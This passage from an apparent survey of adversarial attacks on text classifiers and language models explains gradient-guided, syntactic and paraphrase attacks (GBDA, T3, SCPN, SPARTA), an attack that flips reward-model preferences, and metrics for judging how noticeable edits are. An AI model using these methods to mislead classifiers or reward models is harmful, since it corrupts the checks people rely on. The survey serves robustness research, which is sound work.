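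Short lists can instead make the attack fail, because no number of steps will help if no candidate at any position misleads the model. The filters also catch only the mistakes their designers anticipated. In an example from Singh and colleagues, BAE, which also takes its candidates from a masked language model, replaced "powerful" with "short" in "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking. TextGrad's filters would have allowed the swap because "short" is an adjective and not an opposite of "powerful". TextGrad's loss also has no term for meaning, which might have discouraged it.

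The results don't settle which design is better. Hou and colleagues let every attack except GBDA change at most 25% of the words. GBDA could change more, but it was penalized for each change, and its success depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$. On AG News, they set this weight to 200, the top of the range, because lower values gave very poor texts. GBDA then succeeded on 70.28% of items, compared with about 97% in Guo and colleagues' own test. The stronger penalty probably explains much of the difference, although the BERT classifiers were also different. A fair comparison would have to match the attacks on how much they change the text and on whether readers still give it the same label.

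Both attacks also keep the original word order. They can turn "a mood of optimism" into "a spirit of optimism", but they can't move the phrase to the front of the sentence, because that would change many positions at once without replacing any word.

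## Edits guided by sentence structure

Moving a phrase changes the grammar of a sentence. Researchers describe that grammar with a parse tree, a diagram of how the words and phrases fit together. A shortened version of the Soweto sentence has this tree:

```
Sentence
├── Noun phrase: Soweto
└── Verb phrase
    ├── Verb: marks
    ├── Noun phrase: its birthday
    └── Prepositional phrase: in a mood of optimism
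```

The term "syntactic attack" covers two nearly opposite kinds of edit. Some attacks keep the tree and change the words in it, for example by writing "spirit" instead of "mood". Others change the tree and try to keep the meaning. Moving the last phrase to the front gives "In a mood of optimism, Soweto marks its birthday":

```
Sentence
├── Prepositional phrase: in a mood of optimism
├── Noun phrase: Soweto
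└── Verb phrase
    ├── Verb: marks
    └── Noun phrase: its birthday
```

Keeping a sentence's grammatical structure does little to preserve its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), a study of how language models rely on grammatical patterns, starts from the template "Common knowledge suggests that X typically pairs with Y". The sentence "Common Jell-O orbits that X vertically collapses beyond Y" has the same sequence of parts of speech but is meaningless.

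Changing a sentence's structure can mislead a model even without a search for the most damaging change. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on 1,000 reading questions after switching sentences between active and passive, inserting relative clauses and reordering phrases, without changing the correct answers. The model's accuracy fell from 76.21% to 72.34%. An attack that searches for harmful structures should reduce accuracy much further.

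### Why gradients are hard to use here

To edit a sentence's grammar tree, an attacker needs a parser to turn the text into a tree and a text generator to turn the edited tree back into a sentence the victim model can read. The generator therefore sits between the edit and the loss. *Sentence Smith* (2025) uses a similar sequence to create test sentences for embedding models, but it edits a graph of the sentence's meaning rather than a tree of its grammar.

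A gradient would have to pass back through all these steps, but the parser picks one tree out of many and the generator picks one word at a time. These choices are discrete, like GBDA's choice of tokens, so their gradient is zero and doesn't show which change to the tree would raise the loss.

The attacker could ignore the tree and treat the new sentence as a set of token swaps, as HotFlip does. In the Soweto example, the nine words are only reordered, but every position would count as a swap, with "In" replacing "Soweto", "a" replacing "marks", and so on. The first-order estimate would have to hold over all nine swaps at once. Many paraphrases also change the number of words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* points out that a gradient computed on the old sentence may then belong to the wrong position in the new one.

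### T3: a gradient search along a fixed tree

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, avoid part of the problem by parsing a sentence once and never changing its tree. Their attack also leaves the original text unchanged, and adds a new sentence to the start of a review or the end of a paragraph to induce a particular wrong answer.

In one example, the victim model reads a paragraph about how Jonathan Powell, the controller of BBC 1, suspended production of *Doctor Who* in 1989. The question is "Who ended the series in 1989?" When T3 adds the sentence "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", the model answers "Donald Trump".

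The attack starts from a seed sentence. For a review, any sentence in it will do. For a question, a set of rules turns the question into a statement with a false answer, in this case "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". A parser then finds the seed's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. For another seed, "I had an emergency situation", the tree looks like this:

```
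had
├── I (subject)
└── situation (object)
    ├── an (determiner)
    └── emergency (modifier)
```

A Tree-LSTM, a type of recurrent network, encodes the sentence from the bottom of its tree up to the root instead of from left to right. It uses the sum of the states of "an" and "emergency" to help compute the state of "situation", then uses the sum of the states of "situation" and "I" to help compute the state of "had". The state of "had", the root, is therefore a 300-number embedding of the whole sentence.

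The attack has two versions. T3(SENT) changes the root embedding, which can affect every word. T3(WORD) changes the embeddings of the individual words, which Wang and colleagues call the leaves. For this five-word seed, T3(WORD) has 1,500 numbers to adjust, compared with 300 for T3(SENT). In their example, T3(WORD) turned the seed into "I had an appalled situation".

If $z$ is the embedding and $\delta$ the change to it, the attack minimizes

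$$\lVert \delta \rVert + c\, f(z + \delta), \qquad f = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the victim model's score for class $i$ on the original text with the added sentence, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the new sentence close to the seed. The second term, weighted by $c$, is the margin loss for a chosen target class, up to a constant.

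Suppose the target is five stars, one star leads it by 2, and $\kappa$ and $c$ are both 1. The objective starts at 2. A change of length 0.5 that puts five stars ahead by 1.5 lowers the objective to 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. A bigger lead would not lower it further, so the attack can then lower it only by making the change smaller. For question answering, the loss has two of these terms, one for the position where the answer starts and one for where it ends.

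A decoder turns the changed embedding back into words, working down the same tree from the root. To choose each word, it uses the parent word it chose, the parent's state and the type of link between parent and child. Picking the top-scoring word would block the gradient, so during the search T3 uses a softmax with a falling temperature. The gradient can then pass from the victim model's loss through the decoder to $\delta$, and it doesn't have to pass through the parser because the tree is fixed. After the search, the decoder picks the top-scoring words for the final text.

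T3 keeps a sentence's syntax tree and changes its words. For example, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" and "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" have the same structure, word for word. When the attacker wants a specific false answer, T3 also keeps that answer fixed. To avoid contradicting the paragraph, the added sentence must not share words with the sentence that contains the true answer. This is a crude test, since two sentences can contradict each other without sharing words.

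### What T3 achieved

Wang and colleagues first attacked two models that predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, both about 70% accurate before the attack. They tried to make the models predict five stars for reviews with fewer than three stars, and one star for reviews with more than three. Like their attack, Seq2Sick, another gradient-based attack, could edit only the sentence added to the review. The last column gives results for sentences that each attack built against the other model.

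| Victim model | Attack | Reached the target rating | Reached it with sentences built for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | T3(WORD) | 99.0% | 49.9% |
| BERT | Seq2Sick | 97.4% | 21.8% |
| Self-attentive network | T3(WORD) | 95.6% | 51.6% |
| Self-attentive network | Seq2Sick | 93.3% | 33.3% |

The tree gave little advantage when the attacker had the victim model's gradients, but T3's sentences transferred better. The sentence-level version was much weaker, leaving BERT with 36.3% accuracy, compared with 0.7% after T3(WORD).

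The question-answering test used 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The attacker chose the position of the false answer, and T3 determined its wording. BiDAF is a recurrent model from 2016, and AddSent is an earlier attack that adds distracting sentences without using gradients. The figures are the share of questions each model answered exactly right.

| Attack | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
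| None | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| AddSent | 46.8% | 25.3% |
| T3(SENT) | 49.1% | 29.3% |
| T3(WORD) | 29.3% | 15.0% |

T3(SENT) did slightly less damage than AddSent, so optimising the root embedding brought no gain over a good distracting sentence. T3(WORD) did considerably more damage. It also made BERT give one specific false answer, such as "Donald Trump", to 43.4% of the questions. A universal trigger did so for 1.4%, but the comparison favours T3 because it generates a new sentence for each paragraph.

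Much of T3's success depends on its seed. BERT's exact-match score fell to 29.3% when the seeds were made from the question, but only to 67.9% when they were random sentences. The rules that turn a question into a statement do not use gradients, so the gradient search accounts for only part of these results.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the tree-based pair with an ordinary encoder and decoder, which treat a sentence as a sequence of words. BiDAF's exact-match score then fell only to 51.3%. This supports the use of trees, but not conclusively, because the ordinary version was also worse at reproducing unedited sentences.

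### Whether T3 misled readers

T3 leaves the original text intact, so the main question is whether human readers still answer correctly after reading the extra sentence. Wang and colleagues gave 505 online workers 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task, and took a majority vote on each text.

| Task | Original text | With T3(SENT) | With T3(WORD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 95% | 82% | 82% |
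| Questions (word overlap with the right answer) | 91.0 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

Readers did far better than the models, but the sentence still affected them. Their error rate on sentiment rose from 5% to 18%. On the questions, Wang and colleagues found that most of the readers' wrong answers were not the false answer T3 had planted. They attribute part of the drop to tied votes, which they had settled at random. Settling every tie in favour of the answer closest to the truth raises the readers' score from 82.9 to 89.2. This correction is generous, so the true score probably lies between the two.

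In a separate test, 28 workers compared 600 pairs of sentences from the two versions of T3. They preferred T3(SENT) in 65.67% of the sentiment pairs and 69.50% of the question pairs. This shows that the root-level attack produces better sentences than the word-level one, but the workers did not compare either with ordinary human writing.

Wang and colleagues say that these examples are much less noticeable to people than to models, but didn't ask readers whether they had noticed anything. The added sentences are easy to spot. "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" has the wrong preposition and no connection to the paragraph. T3(WORD) added "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump" to the end of a passage about Nikola Tesla's exercise habits, so a fixed dependency tree evidently does not guarantee a grammatical sentence.

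### SCPN: new structures without gradients

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) changes a sentence's parse tree. Its system, SCPN, takes a sentence and a template for the structure of the paraphrase, which is the top two levels of a parse tree. For "She drove home", the template specifies only a sentence made up of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

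SCPN was trained on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence was a machine translation of the other's Czech version. A parser labeled the structure of every sentence, and SCPN learned to write the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second one's parse tree.

The attack works by trial and error:

1. It draws ten templates at random from the 20 most common.
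2. One network expands each template into a full parse tree.
3. A second network writes a paraphrase to fit that tree.
4. A filter removes paraphrases that have drifted too far from the original in wording or meaning.
5. The victim model reads the rest, and the attack succeeds if it gets any of them wrong.

The choice of templates does not depend on the victim model's gradients or outputs. Iyyer and colleagues suggest using such feedback in future work.

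One successful edit turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". This is the same change of structure as in the Soweto example, and the review is still clearly negative. Some templates don't suit the sentence, though: SCPN rewrote "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" as "look at the time the thief comes".

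Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back and mostly changes words instead of structure. Each method had ten attempts per text. The victim models were small recurrent networks that classified the sentiment of film reviews (SST) or how two sentences are related (SICK). An edit counted as valid if human workers gave it the original label.

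| Task | Method | Texts with a successful edit | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of how often each method found a valid edit. On SST, the estimate is 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. On SICK, it is 26% for SCPN and 17% for back-translation. SCPN still leads after correcting for validity, but readers judged that more than a fifth of its apparent successes had changed the label.

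In a separate quality test on 100 sentence pairs, workers judged 62.3% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18.3% not to be paraphrases. Back-translation scored about the same, with 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Only 51.6% of SCPN's paraphrases matched the top two levels of the target tree.

### Searching among whole paraphrases

The attack by Lei and colleagues uses gradients, but not for its sentence paraphrases. A paraphrase model generates up to 15 rewrites of each sentence in a document, and a filter removes those that differ too much in meaning. The attack runs the victim model on every remaining rewrite and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the wrong class. It repeats this until the victim model is wrong with enough confidence or the attack has paraphrased the maximum share of sentences, which was 20% for news and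 reviews and 60% for emails.

If that isn't enough, the attack moves on to replacing words. It ranks them by the size of the gradient at each embedding, takes the top five, runs the model on combinations of their possible replacements, and keeps the best combination. It can change at most 20% of the words.

The combined attack lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5% on fake news, from 99.7% to 31.1% on spam and from 96.4% to 30.0% on Yelp reviews. When the attack could change only 10% of the words in a review, it succeeded about 5% of the time, but first paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences raised this to almost 60%. One review of a dog groomer went from being classified as 100% positive to 100% negative after "cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" became "cheaper than some of the big names below".

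Lei and colleagues tested the gradient ranking separately, without paraphrasing any sentences. On Yelp reviews, their word search succeeded against a convolutional network 55.9% of the time. A search that ran the model to choose one word at a time succeeded 45.0% of the time, and an attack that took its replacements directly from the first-order estimate succeeded 9.1% of the time. As in earlier tests, the gradient worked best for making a shortlist. The victim model had some randomness switched on, which could hide the effect of a single word and may explain part of the lead over the one-word search.

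Five people labelled 60 texts, half of them edited. Their majority vote was right on all the edited Yelp reviews and 80% of the edited emails, but only 50% of the edited news. Guessing whether news is real or fake would also be right about 50% of the time, so the news result can't show whether the edits preserved the label. Lei and colleagues report that people did about equally well on the originals, which suggests the task was hard even without the edits.

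Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search near a sentence's embedding, as T3 does, but without the victim model's gradients. They train a generator that turns any list of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter that finds the list for an existing sentence. If $G$ is the generator, $I$ the inverter and $f$ the victim model, the attack looks for the nearest list $\tilde z$ that changes the model's answer:

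$$\min_{\tilde z} \ \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The simpler of their two methods draws 100 random lists close to $I(x)$, turns each into a sentence and runs the victim model on it. If the model's answer never changes, the method widens the range slightly and tries again. The other method starts with a wide range and narrows it, and is about four times faster. Both treat the victim model as a black box.

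The generator can change both words and structure, and the condition depends only on the model's answer, not the correct one. In one example, the premise is that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. To mislead a simple classifier, the attack changed the hypothesis to "The man is walking by the dog". To mislead a more accurate classifier, it had to change the hypothesis to "A man is winning a race", which is a different claim.

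A pilot study with 20 sentence pairs found the same pattern. Readers judged 86% of the edits against the weaker of two classifiers grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For edits against the stronger classifier, the figures were 78% and 58%. Staying close to the original in the generator's space thus helps preserve grammar, but does much less to preserve meaning when the classifier is hard to mislead.

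### Recent attacks

Attacks that use a victim model's gradients to choose a new sentence structure were still very rare in 2025 and 2026, if any existed. Most recent methods that rewrite whole sentences don't use gradients. *destroR* (2025) tests Bangla language models with paraphrases and back-translation. *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a parse tree to pick out phrases, paraphrases them one at a time, swaps in random synonyms, and then trains models on the results. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) avoids the text generator by training a model on "continuous paraphrases", changes to the model's internal states that are never turned into readable sentences.

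*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer form of the search near an embedding. It attacks models that mark the part of an image that answers a question, such as what a girl might use to eat her dessert. The attack encodes the question, samples nearby embeddings and decodes them into paraphrases. Reinforcement learning then shifts the sampling towards paraphrases that make the model mark the wrong area. An attempt counts as a success if the marked area's overlap with the correct area falls by at least 10% and an automatic check accepts the paraphrase.

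On one set of questions, SPARTA succeeded against the model LISA-7B 42.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for asking a language model for a paraphrase and 8.4% for the gradient-based GBDA. These rates are probably too high, because in a test, human annotators rejected about a third of the paraphrases that the automatic check had accepted. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that some of SPARTA's paraphrases may sound unnatural.

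*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the recent method closest to a gradient-guided rewrite. The attack tries to make a reward model prefer the worse of two answers. It finds the five tokens in each answer with the largest gradients and prompts GPT-4o to rewrite the text at those positions without changing the meaning. It then computes new gradients and repeats, up to 15 times. On a set of conversations about harmful topics, the attack reversed between 30.7% and 53.2% of the preferences that four reward models originally got right.

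GPT-4o sometimes changed sentence structure as well as words. In one answer, it changed advice to breathe deeply "instead of turning to alcohol" into advice to relax "without reaching for a drink", and moved the phrase from the middle of the sentence to the end. The gradient only marked which tokens to rewrite, and the new word order came from GPT-4o.

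## Automatic measures of how noticeable an edit is

An attack may test thousands of candidate edits, too many for people to judge, so attackers use software to estimate whether each edit stays close to the original and reads well. The usual measures count changes, compare embeddings or score fluency.

Four edits of the sentence "This was a good movie" show how each measure can fail: misspelling "good" as "goood", replacing it with "bad", inserting "not" before "a", and reordering the sentence as "A good movie this was". A good measure would accept the misspelling and the reordering, since a reader would still take both sentences as praise, and reject the other two edits.

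### Counting changes

Levenshtein distance suits character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define it step by step. If $a$ and $b$ are two strings, and $a^-$ and $b^-$ are the same strings without their first characters, then

$$d(a,b)=\begin{cases}\max(|a|,|b|) & \text{if } a \text{ or } b \text{ is empty}\\ d(a^-,b^-) & \text{if the first characters match}\\ 1+\min\{d(a^-,b),\ d(a,b^-),\ d(a^-,b^-)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

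The three options in the last line delete, insert and replace a character.

Papers on word-level attacks usually report the share of words changed, which for replacements is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the text. The table below applies the Levenshtein formula to whole words and divides the result by five, the number of words in the original, so that the measure also covers insertions and reordering.

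| Edited sentence | Still praise? | Levenshtein distance | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This was a goood movie | Yes | 1 | 20% |
| This was a bad movie | No | 3 | 20% |
| This was not a good movie | No | 4 | 20% |
| A good movie this was | Yes | 19 | 80% |

The reordered sentence has a distance of 19 because the shortest sequence of edits deletes nine characters at the front, inserts nine at the end and capitalises the "a". A limit of three characters would reject the reordering but accept "bad". A limit of one would reject "bad" but still allow "not" to be changed to "now" in a sentence containing "not". The share of words changed is the same for the harmless misspelling and for both reversals of meaning.

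### Comparing embeddings

Sentence-embedding similarity is an attempt to measure meaning. An encoder $E$ turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\text{Sim}(x,x')=\frac{E(x)\cdot E(x')}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\ \lVert E(x')\rVert}.$$

Identical texts score 1. Most attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

A very simple encoder shows what can go wrong. Suppose it adds up word embeddings of two numbers each: (1, 1) for "good", (1, −1) for "bad" and (1, 0) for every other word. The original sentence becomes (5, 1). Replacing "good" with "bad" gives (5, −1), which has a cosine similarity to the original of 24/26, or 0.92. Inserting "not" instead gives (6, 1), with a similarity of 0.9995, because a sum can't represent how "not" affects the words that follow it. Reordering the words doesn't change the sum, so it correctly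 scores 1.

The same similarity threshold is also much looser for a long text. In a 200-word review with a single "good", replacing that word with "bad" would give a similarity of 0.99995. Real encoders take some context into account and should handle "not" better than this one, but a single word still has less influence in a longer text.

Real encoders also seem to penalise typos heavily. On the sentence-pair task RTE, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that Charmer changed an average of 1.55 characters per text, with an average USE similarity of 0.86. TextFooler, which replaces whole words, changed 7.42 characters but scored 0.88. On AG News, DeepWordBug, a query-based attack that puts typos in important words, changed fewer characters than BAE but scored 0.78 against BAE's 0.97. These averages cover different texts because the attacks succeeded on different ones. Still, requiring a similarity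 of at least 0.9 would probably reject many typos that a reader could easily correct.

BERTScore compares texts token by token and suits word and token replacements. Guo and colleagues use its recall version:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j}\ v_i \cdot v'_j.$$

$v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the original in its context, and $v'_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th token of the edited text. The formula matches each original token with its closest counterpart in the edited text. The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are larger for rarer tokens.

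The score counts matches only for the original tokens, so inserting "not" would leave it at exactly 1 if the embeddings didn't depend on context. Context lowers it somewhat, though perhaps not by enough to reject the edit. Replacing "good" with "bad" affects mainly one term of the sum. If all five words had equal weight and the match between "good" and "bad" were 0.8, the score would still be 0.96. A misspelling such as "goood" could easily score lower than "bad", since the tokeniser may split it into unrelated pieces.

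Two texts can have a high BERTScore even when their content differs. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of human reviews of scientific papers. The average BERTScore was 0.8403 for two reviews of the same paper and 0.8468 for two reviews of different papers. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, separated the two groups clearly, at 0.4148 and 0.2188. Reviews share a format and a vocabulary of judgment, which may explain the BERTScore result. The comparison doesn't show how BERTScore ranks small edits of a single text.

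### Scoring fluency and grammar

Perplexity comes from the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})\right).$$

It suits word replacements and rewritten sentences. The original text appears nowhere in the formula, so perplexity cannot detect a change of meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 for three sentences much like the ones above:

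| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

Any limit that accepted the typo would also accept an edit that reverses the opinion. Inserting "not" produces ordinary English, so it should pass easily. "A good movie this was" has an unusual word order, so it would probably score worse than "This was a bad movie".

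Perplexity also depends on length. If an odd word adds 10 to a text's total log-loss, it multiplies the perplexity by $e^2$, or about 7.4, in a text of five tokens, but by only 1.05 in a text of 200. The same study's results follow this pattern. On the short sentences of MNLI, Charmer's edits had a perplexity of 999 and TextGrad's had 360. On the longer items of AG News, Charmer's had 161 and TextGrad's had 298. A few typos barely affect the average log-loss of a long text, whereas TextGrad's edits to AG News were much more extensive.

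To count added grammar errors, researchers run a checker such as LanguageTool on both texts and subtract:

$$\Delta G = G(x') - G(x).$$

The checker should find no new error in "This was a bad movie" or "This was not a good movie", but it would flag "goood" as a misspelling. Like perplexity, this measure suits edits meant to produce normal prose, and would reject most character edits by design.

### Penalties during the attack and filters afterwards

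Any of these measures can be used to filter out candidates or score the finished texts. A measure is useful as a penalty in gradient descent only if it changes smoothly as the attack adjusts token probabilities.

| Measure | Best suited to | Usable as a penalty in gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | Character edits | No |
| Share of words changed | Word replacements | Only as an expected number of edits |
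| Sentence-embedding similarity | Word replacements, paraphrases | In principle, but usually a filter |
| BERTScore | Word and token replacements | Yes |
| Perplexity | Word replacements, rewritten sentences | Yes, through the log-likelihood |
| Added grammar errors | Word replacements, rewritten sentences | No |

GBDA extends the log-likelihood to mixtures of tokens by averaging. If a position is 60% "good" and 40% "great", and the language model's losses for those words are 2 and 3, the position contributes 2.4. A small increase in the share of "great" raises the penalty by a small amount, so gradient descent can use it. BERTScore can take mixtures in the same way. USE similarity is also a smooth function of its input embeddings, but the encoder would have to accept the same mixtures of tokens as the victim model. TextGrad makes the number of edited positions smooth by adding up each position's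 probability of being edited. A grammar checker applies its rules to finished text and gives no gradient.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a gradient-free attack on victim models that return only a label. The attack uses all of these measures, deciding whether to accept a candidate partly from a weighted sum. The weights are 0.50 for reducing the share of words changed, 0.25 for USE similarity, 0.15 for avoiding new grammar errors and 0.10 for perplexity. (As printed, the perplexity term rises as the text becomes less fluent, which would reward worse writing, so the formula probably has a sign error.) Combining the measures doesn't remove the weakness they share. In the example, "bad" changes the same share of words as "goood" and scores better on perplexity and grammar.

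A measure also becomes weaker evidence once an attack has optimised it. TextGrad selects for low perplexity, but when Hou and colleagues had four annotators label 100 of its successful edits, the annotators gave the original label only 43.5% of the time on average.

### Reading GBDA's examples

Guo and colleagues write that GBDA makes minimal changes and preserves most of the original meaning. Their examples give this claim mixed support. The first three examples in this table come from the sentence-pair task MNLI, where "entailment" means the second sentence follows from the first.

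| Original wording | Edited wording | Change in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| no assigned value | varying assigned value | Contradiction to entailment |
| loops of worry | loops of hell | Entailment to neutral |
| a living desert camel | a living desert animal | Contradiction to entailment |
| European Commission; talks with Turkey | eurozone Union; talks with Barcelona | World to Business |
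| PC Market; personal computers | PC Index; personal consumers | Science to Business |

The edit in the pesticide example changes the meaning, although it replaces only one of 11 words and has a Levenshtein distance of 6. The first sentence says that concentrations should not exceed official limits "where available". The second originally says that the maximum concentration in water has no assigned value, and the edited version says that it has a varying one. The edited version fits the first sentence much better, so it is reasonable for the model's answer to change.

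Guo and colleagues also cite this swap as evidence that GBDA tends to keep a word's part of speech without an explicit rule, although "no" is a determiner and "varying" acts here as an adjective.

The camel example is a better candidate for an adversarial edit. "Animal" is a more general word for the same creature, and a living animal still seems unable to be the Desert Ghost, at least if the name is literal. The model's confidence in its new answer was only 51%. "Loops of hell" keeps the general sense of distress, but readers could disagree about whether it still follows from "circles of worry".

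Changing "Turkey" to "Barcelona" makes the news item false and confusing. In the headline, Turkey is still a step closer to Brussels, but the accession talks in the text are now with a Spanish city. The edit changes the meaning, but the story is still about international politics, so "World" remains a reasonable label. A careful reader would notice the edit, even though it changes only three of 32 words and would fit within a 10% budget.

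In the last example, the original item is a market forecast, and the model was only 76% confident that it belonged under Science. Business would have been a defensible label even before the edit, and replacing "computers" with "consumers" makes it more defensible. None of the measures above shows whether the original label was doubtful.

### One attack, three success rates

Three studies ran GBDA against BERT classifiers on AG News and reported success rates of about 97%, 70% and 42%. Their results for other attacks also differed. The table gives each success rate, with the average USE similarity in brackets where the study reports it. The rates for Guo and colleagues are calculated from the drop in accuracy.

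| Attack | Guo and colleagues (2021) | Hou and colleagues (2022) | Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97% (0.82) | 70.28% | 42.09% (0.93) |
| BERT-Attack | 89% (0.63) | 62.41% | 29.90% (0.93) |
| BAE | 86% (0.75) | 67.97% | 17.09% (0.97) |
| TextFooler | 87% (0.57) | 59.43% | 78.98% (0.84) |

GBDA has no edit budget, so its success depends heavily on its similarity penalty. Guo and colleagues tuned that penalty on held-out data and added no filter after the attack. Hou and colleagues used a heavier penalty, which probably explains much of the fall in GBDA's success rate from 97% to 70%, although they also attacked a different BERT classifier. They limited the other three attacks to changing 25% of the words, which helps explain their lower success rates.

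Like Guo and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier from the TextAttack library, so a different kind of victim model is unlikely to explain the fall from 97% to 42%. They say they used each attack's default settings. The rise in similarity from 0.82 to 0.93 suggests that GBDA ran with a stronger penalty. Their results on other tasks fit this explanation, since GBDA succeeded on 97.97% of MNLI texts with a similarity of 0.73, but on only 47.16% of QNLI texts with a similarity of 0.93.

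Some of the rise in similarity could come from selection. If an attack succeeds only on texts that need small changes, its successful edits will be closer to the originals, whatever the penalty. Chance also affects the results: another table in the same paper gives GBDA's success rate on AG News as 46.71%, presumably from a separate run, since the attack samples tokens at random. The difference between the two tables is small compared with the gap between the studies.

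A success rate therefore depends partly on the limits placed on the attack. TextGrad's success rate on film reviews, for instance, roughly tripled between its smallest and largest budgets. The number of attempts is another limit, but papers report it less prominently.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, show that an attacker who can try many edits of a text would succeed far more often than a model's average accuracy suggests. They generated at least 100 edited versions of each film review at each level of editing. At the lowest level of random typos, the model RoBERTa classified 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews.

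One proposal is to report accuracy at several levels of editing and give the most weight to the lightest edits. In one example, the lightest level counts for half of the final score, the next for a quarter, and so on. RoBERTa's worst-case accuracy under typos was 35.5%, 13.5% and 2.1% at the three lightest levels, and its final score was 21.4. The weighting limits the influence of heavily edited texts, but the choice of weights is arbitrary.

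### Which measures agree with readers

In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate edits from TextFooler and another synonym attack. The edits often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. To get edits that people accepted, they had to raise the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentence embeddings. With these thresholds and a grammar check, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

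This is strong evidence that loose limits accounted for most of the success of those word-replacement attacks, but it doesn't show that the models were robust. Charmer misled BERT on almost every AG News item with a few character edits. Its average similarity of 0.95 is below the 0.98 threshold, so thresholds meant to preserve meaning in synonym swaps would reject many readable typos.

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tested how closely three automatic scores followed human ratings of how similar sentences were in meaning, using machine translation data. The character-based score chrF followed the ratings most closely. METEOR, which counts synonyms and related word forms as well as exact word matches, came second, and BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, came third.

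ChrF counts short runs of characters that two texts share. A simplified version, using only runs of three letters and ignoring spaces and capitals, is

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{shared runs}}{\text{runs in the original} + \text{runs in the edited text}}.$$

"This was a good movie" has 15 such runs. The edited versions score as follows, with one synonym added for comparison:

| Edit | Runs in the edited text | Shared runs | Score |
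|---|---|---|---|
| "goood" | 16 | 15 | 0.97 |
| "A good movie this was" | 15 | 13 | 0.87 |
| Inserted "not" | 18 | 13 | 0.79 |
| "bad" for "good" | 14 | 10 | 0.69 |
| "great" for "good" | 16 | 10 | 0.65 |

A chrF threshold of 0.8 would sort the first four edits correctly, which none of the other measures does reliably. But the synonym "great" scores below "bad" because chrF compares spelling, which happens to follow meaning well in this example except when the vocabulary changes. Its success in translation may therefore not carry over to attacks that swap synonyms.

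Michel and colleagues also changed the definition of success. They measured how much of the source sentence's meaning survived the edit, $s_{\text{src}}$, and what fraction of the translation's quality was lost, $d_{\text{tgt}}$. An attack succeeds only if

$$s_{\text{src}}(x,x') + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1.$$

If the edited source has a similarity of 0.8 to the original and the translation loses 30% of its score, the sum is 1.1 and the attack succeeds. If the source similarity is 0.5, the same loss gives a sum of 0.8 and the attack fails. The rule discounts bad translations of sentences whose meaning the attack has already badly changed, although it depends on the quality of the similarity score.

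For classification, Chen and colleagues compared USE similarity, added grammar errors, perplexity and the amount of editing with human judgments of validity. They sorted edited texts into five levels by each measure and averaged the human scores at each level. With a good measure, the human score would rise steadily across the levels. The amount of editing came closest to this pattern. The other three followed it inconsistently and could not reliably separate valid edits from invalid ones.

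A simple count was thus more useful than the sophisticated measures. It had some advantage in the comparison, because Chen and colleagues define the amount of editing differently for each type of attack but use a single similarity threshold for all of them. They also describe their approach as an approximation. An edit with a low count is more likely to be valid on average, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

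### Language models as judges

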